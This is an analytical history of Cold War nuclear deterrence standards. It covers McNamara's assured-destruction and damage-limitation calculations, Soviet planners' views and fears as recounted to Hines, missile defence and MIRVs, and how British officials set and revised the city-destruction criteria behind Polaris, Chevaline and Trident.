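Payload weight was a convenient common measure because a thousand pounds of payload did similar damage whether the Soviet Union packed it into one large warhead or several smaller ones. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of a warhead's yield, so the area grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds, the same adjustment used to calculate equivalent megatons. An eight-megaton warhead therefore destroys about four times the area that a one-megaton warhead does. Warhead weight rises in roughly the same proportion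 as the area destroyed.

Fallout shelters were by far the best value. A $5.2 billion national programme would save 20 to 30 per cent of the American population, or 40 to 60 million people, across a wide range of attacks.

Missile defence came next. Spending $25 billion on missile and bomber defences would raise the share of Americans surviving an attack by 400 Soviet missiles from 52 to 77 per cent. The January study had found that blast shelters saved about as many lives for the money but did not protect factories. Missile defences also needed bomber defences, because Soviet aircraft could otherwise bomb the cities that had become expensive to attack with missiles.

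Counterforce was good value up to one reliable American missile per Soviet silo, but a second was often not worth the cost. Neither could destroy submarines at sea or missiles that had already left their silos. In the January study, preserving 60 per cent of American industry cost $11 billion if the United States could not target 100 of the Soviet missiles, and $27 billion if it could not target 250.

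The analysts then accounted for a Soviet response. The January study estimated how much the United States would have to spend on protection for every dollar that the Soviet Union spent on attacking its cities. The figures below assume Soviet spending of $15 billion.

| Americans surviving | Three Soviet missiles at each site | One Soviet missile at each site |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | $0.50 | $0.90 |
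| 62% | $0.90 | $1.60 |
| 69% | $1.90 | $2.60 |
| 75% | $3.30 | $4.30 |

The United States could afford enough protection to save half its people, but saving three-quarters would have been very expensive. The Soviet Union could also raise the cost just by spreading its missiles out.

Kent's memoir states the main conclusion as a general rule that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American investment in damage limitation, and at less expense. The September study's analysts were more hopeful. They thought the United States could keep a significant ability to limit damage at reasonable cost, and that if the two sides spent equal amounts, 70 to 75 per cent of Americans would survive. But they assumed the Soviet Union would strike second, after American missiles had hit its silos. In one of their comparisons, survival was 14 percentage points lower if the Soviet Union struck first and fired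 everything at American cities.

McNamara told President Johnson that, with no new protection, a Soviet attack could kill 163 million of a projected 210 million Americans. Spending $30 billion on such protection could cut the deaths to 78 million if the Soviet Union attacked cities at once, or to 41 million if it delayed attacking them long enough for American missiles to destroy some of its weapons.

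These gains might not last. In McNamara's example, the United States had spent $20 billion and expected 54 per cent of its people to survive. Another $10 billion would raise that to 62 per cent, but the Soviet Union could cancel the improvement with 250 new missiles costing about $6 billion. To be sure of saving 80 per cent, the United States would have to spend about four times as much as its opponent. McNamara acknowledged that Moscow might not respond, but he didn't want to spend tens of billions of dollars on that hope.

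The cost advantage was sometimes smaller. In 1966 McNamara considered a limited defence of 25 cities that would add about $10 billion to approved spending (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*). He thought the Soviet Union could restore its ability to retaliate with 200 mobile missiles, also costing about $10 billion. A heavier defence of 52 cities and the Soviet response to it would each cost about $20 billion. Even at equal cost this was a bad bargain, because both countries would be poorer and American cities would be no safer. McNamara rejected the goal of keeping American deaths very low against any possible Soviet attack because he thought it was probably infeasible.

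Others thought he was giving up too soon. Another study, *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, concluded that the United States could preserve a significant measure of superiority and that superiority had seemed stabilising in recent crises. It conceded that those crises might have turned out just as well without superiority, but said there was no known evidence to prove this. When the Joint Chiefs met Johnson in December 1966, they also still disagreed with McNamara about missile defence, a new bomber and a new intercontinental missile, according to the *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966).

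### City damage and the war plan

McNamara measured his forces by what they could do to cities, but he did not intend to fire them all at cities. He told Johnson that this would be a poor use of them, since the warheads beyond the first 400 would achieve so little. According to the 1963 comment on the Pentagon's plans, a force with 1,200 Minuteman missiles could retaliate against 215 urban and industrial targets, about a sixth of the total, as well as 649 urgent military targets and 367 other military ones.

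Attacking military targets would not necessarily kill fewer civilians. McNamara estimated that after missiles had struck Soviet cities, bombers attacking military targets would kill about as many people through fallout alone as they would by bombing the remaining towns.

The requirement governed how many weapons the Pentagon bought, but the joint staff in Omaha chose their targets on a different principle, which was to make the best use of whatever weapons were available. In 1960 Kent, then a colonel, had used this principle to help the Air Force win approval for the first national war plan. The Navy and Army had objected that the plan overestimated how many bombers would get through and how hard industrial targets were to destroy. Kent's argument made these objections irrelevant to approval, because the plan was no longer presented as showing how much destruction was enough.

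A plan of that kind has no natural stopping point, since every new weapon needs a target. McNamara's civilians tried to examine it. Kent recalls that in the middle or late 1960s three Pentagon analysts criticised its assumptions, and that the Air Force's chief of staff suspected them of wanting to take the planning away from Omaha. By then the planners had plenty of weapons to assign. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 Polaris launchers and about 600 long-range bombers.

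## Why Washington and Moscow disagreed about how much was enough

Soviet planners who faced those launchers doubted that much of their force could retaliate after an American first strike. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who headed the science and technology committee of the Soviet missile troops, calculated that the country could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The missile troops' research institute put the figure at 10 per cent. WSEG-50, an American study, had rated Soviet survivability far higher and concluded that neither side could disarm the other.

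Kalashnikov's figures come from *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a study based on interviews with Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials. John Hines, a former analyst for the US government, had no access to the relevant Soviet archives for the years after 1963. His witnesses were old and loyal to their institutions. They sometimes contradicted one another on details but mostly agreed on the larger points, and their accounts fit the lectures of the Soviet General Staff academy, which an Afghan colonel copied down between 1973 and 1975.

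### What Moscow required

None of these officials described a Soviet equivalent of McNamara's assured destruction requirement. General Vladimir Dvorkin, who ran the missile troops' institute, recited three things that the Soviet Union must "not allow" the United States to believe: that it could attack without suffering devastating retaliation, that it could impose its will in Europe, and that it was strong enough for adventures in the Third World. Only the first concerns minimum deterrence, and Dvorkin gave no number for any of them.

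Soviet strategists also thought the nuclear balance was inherently unstable, because better accuracy or more weapons could quickly put one side ahead. They felt secure only if the Soviet Union was clearly stronger, a standard that both countries could not meet at once. McNamara's requirement of 400 delivered warheads was fixed, at least on paper, but the Soviet requirement rose whenever the American arsenal improved.

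The Soviet leadership accepted the principle of retaliation. In July 1969 its Defense Council met to discuss weapons production for the next 15 years. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued for a force that could survive an attack and strike back. The council agreed but could not choose between two new intercontinental missiles, the SS-17 and the SS-19, so it ordered both.

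### Judging the same silo by different tests

In the 1960s the Soviet military had good reason to be pessimistic about how many of its missiles would survive an attack. Its early missiles took five or six hours to fuel and another two or three to fit with warheads. Between 1964 and 1966 the General Staff put missiles in silos at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and set off conventional explosives in the ground nearby to imitate nuclear strikes. Vitalii Tsygichko, a military analyst who worked on the tests, told Hines that in some soils an explosion a kilometre away could drive a silo three metres out of the ground. A single warhead would typically disable two silos less than two kilometres apart.

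The General Staff then looked at satellite photographs of American silos, which seemed poorly covered and close together. It assumed that American scientists had run similar tests and concluded that the United States did not expect its missiles to survive an attack and must therefore plan to fire them first. Soviet officials called the missiles first-strike weapons for the next two decades.

The two militaries counted losses differently. Soviet planners counted a missile as lost if an attack would stop it from launching within a few hours, even if only by jamming the silo door. American planners counted a Soviet missile as destroyed only if they expected permanent damage visible from a satellite, so they could count a silo as surviving when Soviet planners would count it as lost.

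By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had much stronger silos and could launch within about a minute of an order, but delivering the order was harder. Kalashnikov complained that only one military cable connected Moscow with the Far East, and in 1993 he still thought the improvements had not greatly reduced the expected losses. Engineers designed missiles to fly over the silo fields and broadcast the launch command, and the Soviet Union probably deployed them. The witnesses disagreed about whether it ever deployed an automatic trigger for them, known as the Dead Hand.

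The number of weapons that seem necessary depends heavily on the estimated survival rate. Out of 1,000 missiles, 20 would survive at a rate of 2 per cent and 100 at 10 per cent. Either number is plenty by McGeorge Bundy's standard of one city. But a Soviet planner who wanted 400 missiles left to fire, the same as the number of warheads McNamara wanted delivered, would need 4,000 at the higher rate and 20,000 at the lower one. Buying more missiles was also a poor way to make up for the expected losses, because much of the loss came from failures of command.

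### What each side thought the other valued

American planners had to guess which losses would deter Soviet leaders. *Stability, a Criterion for Evaluating Inspection and Control Systems* (McRae, Lowry and Harrison 1958), an American paper on preventing surprise attack, stated that the East valued human life much less than the West did, and valued industry and property more. It cited no evidence for this. It acknowledged that the critical level of damage was a band of uncertainty rather than a sharp line.

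*An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) quotes a 1969 argument by Harold Brown, later President Carter's secretary of defense, that Soviet leaders might accept heavy losses if they expected the United States to cease to exist and their own country to recover and dominate Europe. He thought they would be thoroughly deterred if they expected to come out of the war no better off than the Americans. By that standard, the damage the United States had to threaten depended partly on how much it would suffer itself.

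By the late 1970s American officials had come to believe that Soviet leaders cared most about their personal power, the survival of the Soviet state and control of Eastern Europe. Carter's Presidential Directive 59 of 1980 threatened all three in order to strengthen deterrence, and officials leaked the gist of it so that Moscow would know. According to Hines, the Soviets understood it as a plan to kill their leaders in a surprise attack, which gave them another reason to fear waiting to launch their own weapons.

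An exercise in 1972 gives vivid evidence of Soviet values. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff planner, was there when officers briefed Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, on a simulated American first strike. In the simulation, the strike killed 80 million people, about a third of the population, and destroyed 85 per cent of Soviet industry. The officers then asked Brezhnev to press a button to order retaliation. He turned pale, his hand shook, and he repeatedly asked his defence minister, Andrei Grechko, to confirm this was only an exercise. Danilevich said the political leaders never took part in another nuclear exercise.

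This is one man's recollection, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Soviet leaders were indifferent to mass death. It doesn't show how much damage it would have taken to deter Brezhnev, because the simulated losses were well above McNamara's standard, and the loss of Leningrad alone might have frightened Brezhnev just as much.

The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the Second World War. Wohlstetter and Rowen had taken the Soviet recovery from it as a sign that Moscow might risk heavy losses again. Soviet commanders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941 and were determined not to absorb another first blow. Grechko reportedly said that retaliation meant waiting to be hit on the head. Because he feared an attack, he limited the strengthening of silos, cancelled a mobile missile in 1968 and preferred large numbers of missiles that could strike first. To Washington, the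 resulting force looked as if it was intended for an attack.

### Aims beyond deterring an attack

Both governments wanted their nuclear weapons to do more than prevent an attack on their own territory. James Schlesinger, the American defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, worried that Moscow expected the United States to defend Western Europe with short-range nuclear weapons but not with its strategic forces. He publicly emphasized smaller nuclear strikes to make it more believable that the United States would use its strategic forces too.

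The Soviet General Staff had to plan how to win a war in Europe, which it increasingly hoped to do without nuclear weapons. General Gelii Batenin told Hines that the SS-20, a medium-range missile deployed in the late 1970s, could serve as an umbrella for advancing Soviet tanks by making NATO hesitate to use nuclear weapons first. That plan required more than the ability to retaliate for an attack on Moscow. NATO could reasonably see the SS-20 as a threat even if the Soviets meant it to prevent nuclear use.

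Some Soviet officials had believed much earlier that they had enough for the narrower task of deterring an unprovoked attack. Iurii Mozzhorin, the head of the missile industry's main research institute, said that by the late 1960s the country had enough long-range missiles not to expect such an attack. But nearly all the witnesses also said they thought the United States was preparing to strike first. Perhaps they felt safe except in a crisis.

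### Worst cases and full order books

In the late 1970s many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability", a period in which accurate new Soviet missiles could destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, concluded from Soviet data that the Soviet missile programme could never have seriously threatened American strategic forces. In the early 1980s Dmitrii Ustinov, Grechko's successor, asked Dvorkin's institute to model an attack on American silos with missiles flying on a lower, faster path. The institute advised against planning such an attack because it would be too inaccurate and unreliable.

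Moscow made the same kind of error about Washington. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the party's defence industry department, insisted to Hines that the Americans had begun work on the MX, a highly accurate missile of the 1980s, in the mid-1960s. Each side could excuse such guesses as caution, but the other side then had to plan against the forces that this caution produced.

Soviet arms makers would have kept building in any case. In 1966 a deputy defence minister objected that the money for stronger silos could buy 72 more launchers. Mozzhorin asked why they didn't build the launchers out of wood and have even more. He won that argument with Ustinov's help, but the factories kept their orders. At one point the Soviet Union was developing 12 intercontinental missiles. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne 2017), which relies heavily on the same interviews, reports that the Soviet Union eventually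 deployed 11 types in 20 variants, while the United States deployed four types in six variants.

Hines thinks the Soviet build-up would have continued even if the United States had stopped its own, because the ministries needed uninterrupted production and Brezhnev was too weak, and later too ill, to overrule them. Bureaucratic politics mattered in Washington too. McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles partly because Congress would accept that number, but he could at least cite a limit when the Air Force asked for more.

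Soviet leaders also suppressed analysis that might have helped them decide how much was enough. In 1968 Mozzhorin told a Defence Ministry council that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war, whether it struck first or second. Tsygichko's institute later found that using even 2 per cent of the available weapons would make it hard to continue fighting. The military classified the results so highly that almost nobody could discuss them. After the 1972 exercise, analysts adjusted their models to assume that more American warheads would miss or fail to explode.

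### Moscow's missile defence

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defence system around Moscow that would eventually have 64 nuclear-armed interceptors. Its leaders did not consider this provocative. In June 1967 President Johnson and McNamara urged Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, to agree to limits on missile defences. Kosygin replied that defences saved lives and that the two countries should limit offensive weapons.

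For an American planner, the interceptors raised the number of warheads needed. Suppose he wants five warheads to reach Moscow. The defenders fire their 64 interceptors one at a time, always at a warhead that is still on its way, and each interceptor has a probability q of destroying its target. He must send about

5 + 64q

An American planner needs 21 warheads if the Soviet interceptors work a quarter of the time and 69 if they always work. He doesn't know how often they will work, so if he is cautious he buys 69, which is 64 more than he would need without the defence. A cautious Soviet planner doesn't know either and has to assume that the interceptors will fail, so the defence gives Moscow little protection it can rely on.

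The Americans also had to guess what the Soviet Union might build next. Some intelligence analysts suspected that the Tallinn line, a large network of new missiles, could intercept ballistic missiles, but it turned out to be a defence against aircraft. The main American response to Soviet missile defences was the MIRV, a missile carrying several warheads that can each hit a different target. A Poseidon submarine had 16 missiles with about ten warheads each, enough to exhaust Moscow's interceptors twice over. The military also wanted MIRVs because they were a cheap way to cover more targets. Britain, with far fewer warheads, had to work much harder to get past the same defence.

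In September 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, an American system he presented as a light defence of cities against China. According to Boylan and colleagues, its designers deliberately left weaknesses that a suitable Soviet attack could exploit, but the Soviets did not believe it. Their disbelief makes sense if they shared Kalashnikov's fears. A hundred good interceptors might stop the whole retaliation if only 20 missiles with one warhead each survived, but would hardly matter against several hundred surviving missiles.

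President Nixon replaced Sentinel in 1969 with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos. By the logic of assured destruction, this should have reassured Moscow, because it left American cities exposed. Boylan and colleagues, who opposed that doctrine, pointed out that the Soviets had treated Sentinel as prudent and became hostile only after Safeguard replaced it. They inferred that Moscow did not think in terms of assured destruction. The evidence is weak, since they conceded that most of the Soviet criticism was aimed at the American "military-industrial complex" and not at the system itself. A Soviet general who considered Minuteman a first-strike weapon also had good reason to object to a system that protected it.

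In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States built its defence at a missile field in North Dakota and shut the system down in 1976.

The treaty capped the number of warheads each side could lose to interceptors, so each needed at most 100 extra, even if every interceptor worked. But a companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers without limiting the warheads on each. The United States kept its MIRVs, which it had justified partly by the need to overwhelm a larger Soviet defence, and the Soviet Union deployed its own. According to Milne, the Soviet deployment roughly tripled the number of warheads on Soviet missiles between 1974 and 1984. Those warheads made Americans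 fear for the survival of their Minuteman missiles.

### Did Moscow accept mutual vulnerability?

The treaty left both countries' cities open to attack. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who had helped negotiate it, argued that Soviet leaders regarded mutual deterrence as basically stable and as the best way to avoid nuclear war. His evidence came mainly from published Soviet writings and conversations with Soviet diplomats during the talks.

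In 1976 the director of central intelligence asked a group of outside experts, known as Team B, to reassess the secret evidence on the Soviet threat. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the group, whose members had been picked for their "more somber view" of that threat. They concluded from Soviet military writings, a network of shelters and the new missiles that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Team B accused government analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned like Americans. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits the team with exposing that error.

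The intelligence agencies also disagreed among themselves. That December, the military agencies said Moscow thought it possible to survive a nuclear war and dominate the world afterwards. The State Department's analysts refused to describe Soviet aims in those terms.

Later evidence supports Team B on several points, and Pipes and his colleagues were right that Soviet strategists did not think like McNamara. Former officials told Hines that the Soviet Union had sought superiority after reaching parity, and that the military never quite abandoned the option of striking first if it expected an American attack. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had never considered vulnerability desirable. In a passage Milne quotes, he also recalled that planners had once thought they could win by using their "general superiority".

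They were wrong about how confident those strategists were. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, told Hines that in practical terms neither side would win a nuclear war. Soviet instructors also acknowledged this in the General Staff lectures of 1973 to 1975. The lectures are stronger evidence than the interviews because they show what Soviet officers were being taught at the time. Podvig likewise found no Soviet plan for winning a nuclear war, and no forces that could have won one.

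Garthoff was closer to the truth about the Soviet fear of war but probably overestimated how comfortable Soviet leaders were with being vulnerable. Milne argues that most of them did not accept vulnerability as permanent until the early 1980s. That is compatible with Akhromeev's pessimism, because a government can know that war would be a catastrophe today and still spend heavily in the hope of making a future war less destructive.

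Many Americans had the same hope. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) finds that people who accepted parity dominated American nuclear policy for only about a decade after the Cuban missile crisis. Advocates of superiority regained influence from the mid-1970s. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) finds that the two governments meant different things by stability, and used the idea to promote their own aims, even in START I, the 1991 treaty that cut both arsenals in the name of strategic stability.

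### What better information could have settled

Better information could have corrected many of the technical errors. If Washington had known how inaccurate Soviet missiles were, it would have worried less about Minuteman. Inspectors could have shown that the Tallinn line was built to shoot down aircraft. But facts do not help much if the two sides judge them by different standards. The Soviet General Staff, for example, had good photographs of American silos but still misunderstood what the missiles were for.

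Some information would also have been dangerous to share. McRae and colleagues warned that inspections could expose weaknesses and make a surprise attack more effective. An attacker's uncertainty helped protect the Soviet force, and Moscow could hardly have proved how fragile its command system was without showing Washington where to strike.

Inspections could not have resolved the conflicts over Europe or stopped the Soviet ministries from wanting more weapons orders. The Soviet General Staff did plan to overrun America's allies, and the United States did threaten to use nuclear weapons first to defend them. Even Brezhnev's planners had no figure for how much damage would have deterred him from attacking in a crisis, and he avoided the subject after 1972.

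## Britain's single submarine on patrol

British officials wrote down how much damage they thought would deter Moscow. In 1959 they considered destroying 40 Soviet cities. By 1978 they were considering as few as four, and the foreign secretary thought a million deaths anywhere in the Soviet Union would be more than adequate. The retaliatory force has changed much less. According to the Royal Navy's *Submarine Service breaks radio silence to reveal mission milestone* (2017), Britain has had at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since April 1969, which the government calls continuous at-sea deterrence.

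### Why one boat takes four

Britain's assured retaliation depends on the one submarine at sea, because it is very hard to find and the boats in port sit at known bases. The other three exist so that one can always relieve it. NukewatchUK's *Royal Navy Vanguard class nuclear armed submarine movements* (2026), an account by campaigners who watch the bases, describes the rotation. One submarine is on patrol, another is in a long refit at Devonport dockyard, and the remaining two are usually at Faslane, in Scotland. A boat just back from patrol needs several months of repairs. A boat about to leave spends roughly a month on exercises, then sails a few days before the one it is relieving comes home.

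A fleet of three could keep one submarine on patrol at all times only if nothing went wrong. With one boat in refit, the other two would have to take turns, and each would have to finish its repairs and training before the other ran out of food. A serious fault in either would interrupt the patrols.

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, estimated that Britain had about 225 warheads in January 2026. About 120 were available for use, and about 40 of those were on the submarine at sea. In 2010 the government planned to cut the stockpile to 180, but in 2021 it set a new ceiling of 260. Britain also has the right to 58 Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy. Each submarine has 16 missile tubes, but *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) reports that the Royal Navy fills only eight.

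Each British warhead has a yield of about 100 kilotons, so forty of them total roughly 8.6 equivalent megatons. That is about 2 per cent of what McNamara wanted to deliver to Soviet cities, and far more than Bundy's one bomb on one city.

Even with four submarines, Britain has barely managed to keep one on patrol lately. According to SIPRI, patrols lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s and have lasted 150 to 200 in recent years. Navy Leaders' *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record* (2025) described a patrol, completed in March 2025, by a submarine reportedly designed to store food for three or four months. The next two patrols lasted 203 and 205 days, and HMS *Vengeance* then completed one of 217 days on 15 November 2026. On the reported dates, these four patrols covered 812 consecutive days, with overlaps of only five or six days. *Vengeance* had to stay out at least a week longer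 than planned because its relief developed a fault and returned to Faslane.

UK Defence Journal's *The crisis behind Britain's record-breaking submarine patrols* points out that when one refit overruns, the other boats must stay out longer to cover the gap. Long patrols then mean longer repairs, which cause further delays. *Vengeance* returned rusty and covered in algae, and had lost many of the rubbery tiles that absorb sonar and muffle its own noise. Altman and Newdick say such losses are typical after a long deployment, but they are unwelcome on a submarine that relies on being quiet to survive.

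The oldest of the four boats is 33 years old. The first of their replacements, the Dreadnought class, was due in 2028 and will now arrive in the early 2030s, so the navy is keeping the old boats in service for 37 or 38 years. In July 2026 the government released £8.4 billion for the deterrent, some of it for the new submarines, but *UK government releases tranche of existing funding for Dreadnought submarines* (Barton, 2026) reports that the money was already in the budget.

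Fenwick (2018), in *(Dis)Continuous Deterrence*, warned that the patrols might lapse between 2032 and 2034. He also found that they had nearly lapsed in the mid-1990s, when the navy was replacing its Polaris submarines with the present class, and that the Ministry of Defence chose not to pay for a safer margin, despite ministers' public commitment to unbroken patrols.

### Forty cities, then fifteen

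British planning began with much larger numbers. Fenwick reports that the Royal Air Force (RAF) at one stage wanted 400 to 575 atomic weapons to destroy 100 Soviet cities. In the late 1950s a joint-service study group called JIGSAW tried to find a more scientific basis for the figure. In *Unacceptable Damage*, Ainslie (2013) used the ministry's declassified files to trace the group's work and what came after.

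JIGSAW looked for the point of breakdown, at which a country would stop functioning. From studying the Second World War, its analysts concluded that Japan had broken down before the atomic bombs fell. They estimated that a country would break down if an attack affected half of its population or three quarters of its urban population. The people affected would include many more than the dead and injured. One estimate was that 300 to 500 one-megaton warheads would do this to Soviet cities, or 100 to 200 if affecting half of the urban population was enough, while another estimate was 17,670.

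In 1959 a second body, the British Nuclear Deterrent Study Group, looked for a deterrent Britain could afford. An official later recalled that the group had tried to balance JIGSAW's "quasi-scientific estimate" against the common view that no sensible Soviet government would give up Moscow, or perhaps Leningrad, to gain any territory. The group settled on 40 cities as targets. JIGSAW calculated that hitting them would take 44 one-megaton weapons, four on Moscow, two on Leningrad and one on each of the others, and would kill 38 million people.

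Enthoven and Smith later estimated that the United States would need a hundred such warheads to kill about that many. The two calculations must have made very different assumptions. A planner who used the wrong table could have been off by a factor of two before considering what would deter an adversary.

Sir Robert Scott, who chaired the study group, thought his colleagues' figure of 40 cities was arbitrary and too high, and he proposed ten. The RAF, whose bombers would have delivered the weapons, thought ten was too few, while the Treasury wanted a low figure to save money. Ministers settled on 15. Nobody seems to have produced evidence that Soviet leaders would risk losing ten cities but not 15.

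### Five cities or twenty

The Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for the prime minister and other ministers, tried again in 1962. It ranked Soviet cities by awarding points for population, government offices, economic importance, military headquarters and telecommunications. It deliberately ignored psychological and political factors, even though it was estimating what would deter people.

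The committee judged that losing 20 major cities would be an unacceptable blow to the Soviet Union. It also thought it reasonable to suppose that the certain loss of the five largest would be enough, because it would put the Soviet Union at an unacceptable disadvantage against the United States. On this view, Britain could deter the Soviet Union without being able to defeat it.

That December the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile that Britain had wanted for its bombers, and agreed to supply Polaris instead. In 1965 the ministry expected 13 of a submarine's 16 missiles to reach their targets, enough to destroy Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities. A second submarine could destroy 13 more cities. One submarine therefore comfortably met the five-city standard, and two could just reach 20.

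A 1967 study put the chance of hitting at least 20 cities with two boats at 96 per cent, if each missile was 75 per cent reliable and there were no effective missile defences. The survival formula gives the same result for 32 independent missiles. But the calculation applies only if both submarines are at sea and undamaged, and that condition was harder to meet. Britain had first planned to build five boats, which would have allowed two on patrol. In 1964 the head of the navy argued unsuccessfully for the fifth, citing the 20-city standard. Officials later accepted that one boat, which could destroy seven to ten cities, would be enough to deter, though with a narrow margin.

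### The Moscow criterion changes its meaning

Officials called the five-city standard the Moscow criterion because Moscow was one of the five. Then the Soviet Union began protecting Moscow with interceptors, which raised some doubt about whether Britain could still hit the city.

In 1971 Hermann Bondi, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, wondered whether Britain's deterrent had to threaten Moscow. He thought the loss of Riga or Odessa might be quite enough to deter an attack on Britain alone, though protecting West Germany would take more. Two officials objected, one of them asking how Britain would explain to the French that its force had been designed for a 50 per cent chance of destroying Riga. Bondi revised his paper to say that a severe threat to major cities other than Moscow "may be enough".

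In April 1972 Admiral Hill-Norton, the chief of the defence staff, presented the opposite view in a study. The reasoning was that Soviet leaders had shown what they valued most by choosing what to defend. If Britain could get through the defences, it could destroy something they considered vital, which would by definition be unacceptable damage. The Joint Intelligence Committee agreed that the ability to destroy Moscow would be sufficient. From then on the Moscow criterion, which had once meant being able to destroy five cities, meant being able to penetrate the defences around Moscow.

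A government that builds its only missile defence around its capital presumably cares about that city, but this does not show that it would accept losing Kiev and Kharkov. Hill-Norton's study conceded that attacking undefended targets might be enough, and preferred Moscow partly because the alternative was hard to prove or quantify. It also noted that the Soviet Union was building a command system that could survive the destruction of Moscow, which made the city less important militarily.

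The new standard was expensive to meet. In June 1973 officials estimated that 12 Polaris warheads had between a 45 per cent chance of getting through to Moscow, in a case they called "worse than worst", and an 88 per cent chance. The attacker's inequality implies that even a 45 per cent chance of retaliation would deter a leader who valued Moscow at more than 2.2 times what he could gain by attacking Britain, and it is hard to think of a Soviet leader who didn't. But the ministry wanted to guarantee the result, so it developed Chevaline, an upgrade that would swamp the interceptors with decoys.

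Chevaline did not enter service until 1982. By 1976 the ministry doubted that one submarine in the Atlantic could still do the required damage to Moscow. Field Marshal Lord Carver, by then chief of the defence staff, suggested either firing from the Mediterranean or aiming at ten other cities. The ministry then proposed that five of the ten would be enough. From 1976 to 1982 Britain could be sure of meeting the Moscow criterion only when two submarines were at sea, and with only one at sea it planned to target the undefended cities instead.

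Britain's targets depended on the navy's maintenance schedule. Michael Quinlan, the ministry's leading thinker on nuclear policy, accepted this only as a temporary arrangement. He argued that the Soviet Union would know an improvement was coming, whereas by cancelling Chevaline Britain would publicly admit that it had given up on being able to strike Moscow. This argument defends Chevaline on grounds of reputation, but it also implies that a threat to five or ten lesser cities could deter the Soviet Union for several years. If so, it isn't obvious why the same threat could not have worked for longer.

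### Duff's options and a million dead

In October 1977 Denis Healey, by then chancellor of the exchequer, was worried about Chevaline's cost, and David Owen, the foreign secretary, doubted that Britain needed to be able to destroy Moscow. They met the prime minister, James Callaghan, and the defence secretary, Fred Mulley, and the four agreed to have the Moscow criterion re-examined. Senior officials turned the re-examination into a study of what a successor to Polaris should be able to do, led by Sir Antony Duff of the Foreign Office. Ron Mason, who had succeeded Bondi as chief scientific adviser, led a companion study of the available weapons. Their joint work became known as the Duff-Mason report.

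Duff's group offered several standards. The last column of the table shows how many submarines, each carrying 16 Trident C4 missiles, would have to be at sea to meet each standard. The C4 was the American missile that Britain first chose to replace Polaris.

| Option | What Britain would destroy | Boats at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soviet command centres in and around Moscow, including bunkers | 2 |
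| 2 | Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities | 1 |
| 3a | Ten cities, not including Moscow | 1 |
| 3b | Thirty targets outside Moscow, with one warhead on each | 1 |

The group thought any of these options would be adequate, but that Option 1 was the most certain to deter and Option 3 the least. "Destroying" a city meant making it break down as a functioning community. By 1978 the ministry thought severe damage to 40 per cent of the buildings would be enough, down from its earlier requirement of 50 per cent. At least 40 per cent of the city's people would die at once.

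Option 1 was not clearly more humane than the others, even though it was aimed at the government. It needed about twice as many warheads, and most would have exploded at ground level in or near Moscow. Ground-level explosions produce much more fallout than airbursts.

Duff's group judged unacceptable damage by two tests. Damage might be unacceptable if it outweighed whatever the Soviet Union could gain by eliminating Britain or seizing its resources, or if it left the Soviet Union unable to compete with the United States and China. The second test requires much more damage. Few leaders would give up superpower status to eliminate Britain, but less damage might also deter them.

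Owen relied on the first test. In December 1978 he wrote to Callaghan that he doubted Soviet leaders would risk even one major city for "the limited prize of an attack on Britain alone". He proposed a standard of one million dead. He also wanted submarines with cruise missiles, which fly low like small aircraft. These missiles were unlikely to meet Duff's standards but had a better chance of meeting a lower one.

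Quinlan replied that a fairly modest strike would kill a million people, and that Duff's options were about ten times as severe. He thought the standard should bear some relation to the 20 million Soviet civilians who had died in the Second World War. He also warned that allies and adversaries would judge Britain by how its new standard compared with France's and with its own previous standard.

Wohlstetter and Rowen had used the same argument from the war dead in 1959, and it is weak here for the same reason. The Soviet Union lost those people after Germany invaded, when the alternative was conquest. Their deaths show how much suffering the country could survive, but not how much its leaders would choose to risk for a gain. Quinlan's point about France concerns British prestige and has little to do with the Soviet threshold.

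The ministry's Defence Policy Staff gave a better reply the following year. They expected Britain to need its deterrent in "circumstances of advanced escalation", when a larger war was already going badly. As Wohlstetter and Rowen had argued, a leader who already expected terrible losses might not be stopped by a few more. Owen had instead pictured a deliberate attack on Britain by a country otherwise at peace, and for that case his figure of a million was probably ample. Neither Owen nor the staff had any direct evidence about Soviet leaders.

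Callaghan, Owen, Healey and Mulley met to discuss the report on 20 December 1978. They thought Duff's options were all "unnecessarily exacting" and that destroying fewer than ten cities, without Moscow, might be enough. Callaghan lost the election in May 1979. That December, Margaret Thatcher's ministers chose the Trident C4, apparently without deciding which standard it had to meet.

### Did the weapons decide the standard?

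Ainslie, a disarmament campaigner who had a reason to reach this conclusion, thinks the ministry repeatedly chose its standards to suit the weapons it wanted. He takes his account of how ministers went from 40 cities to 15 from the historian John Baylis, and several details of the fallback targets from another historian, Kristan Stoddart. Stoddart (2008), in *Maintaining the 'Moscow Criterion'*, also connects the changes in targeting with the later choice of Trident. The basic sequence of events therefore does not depend on Ainslie's word, though the interpretation is his own.

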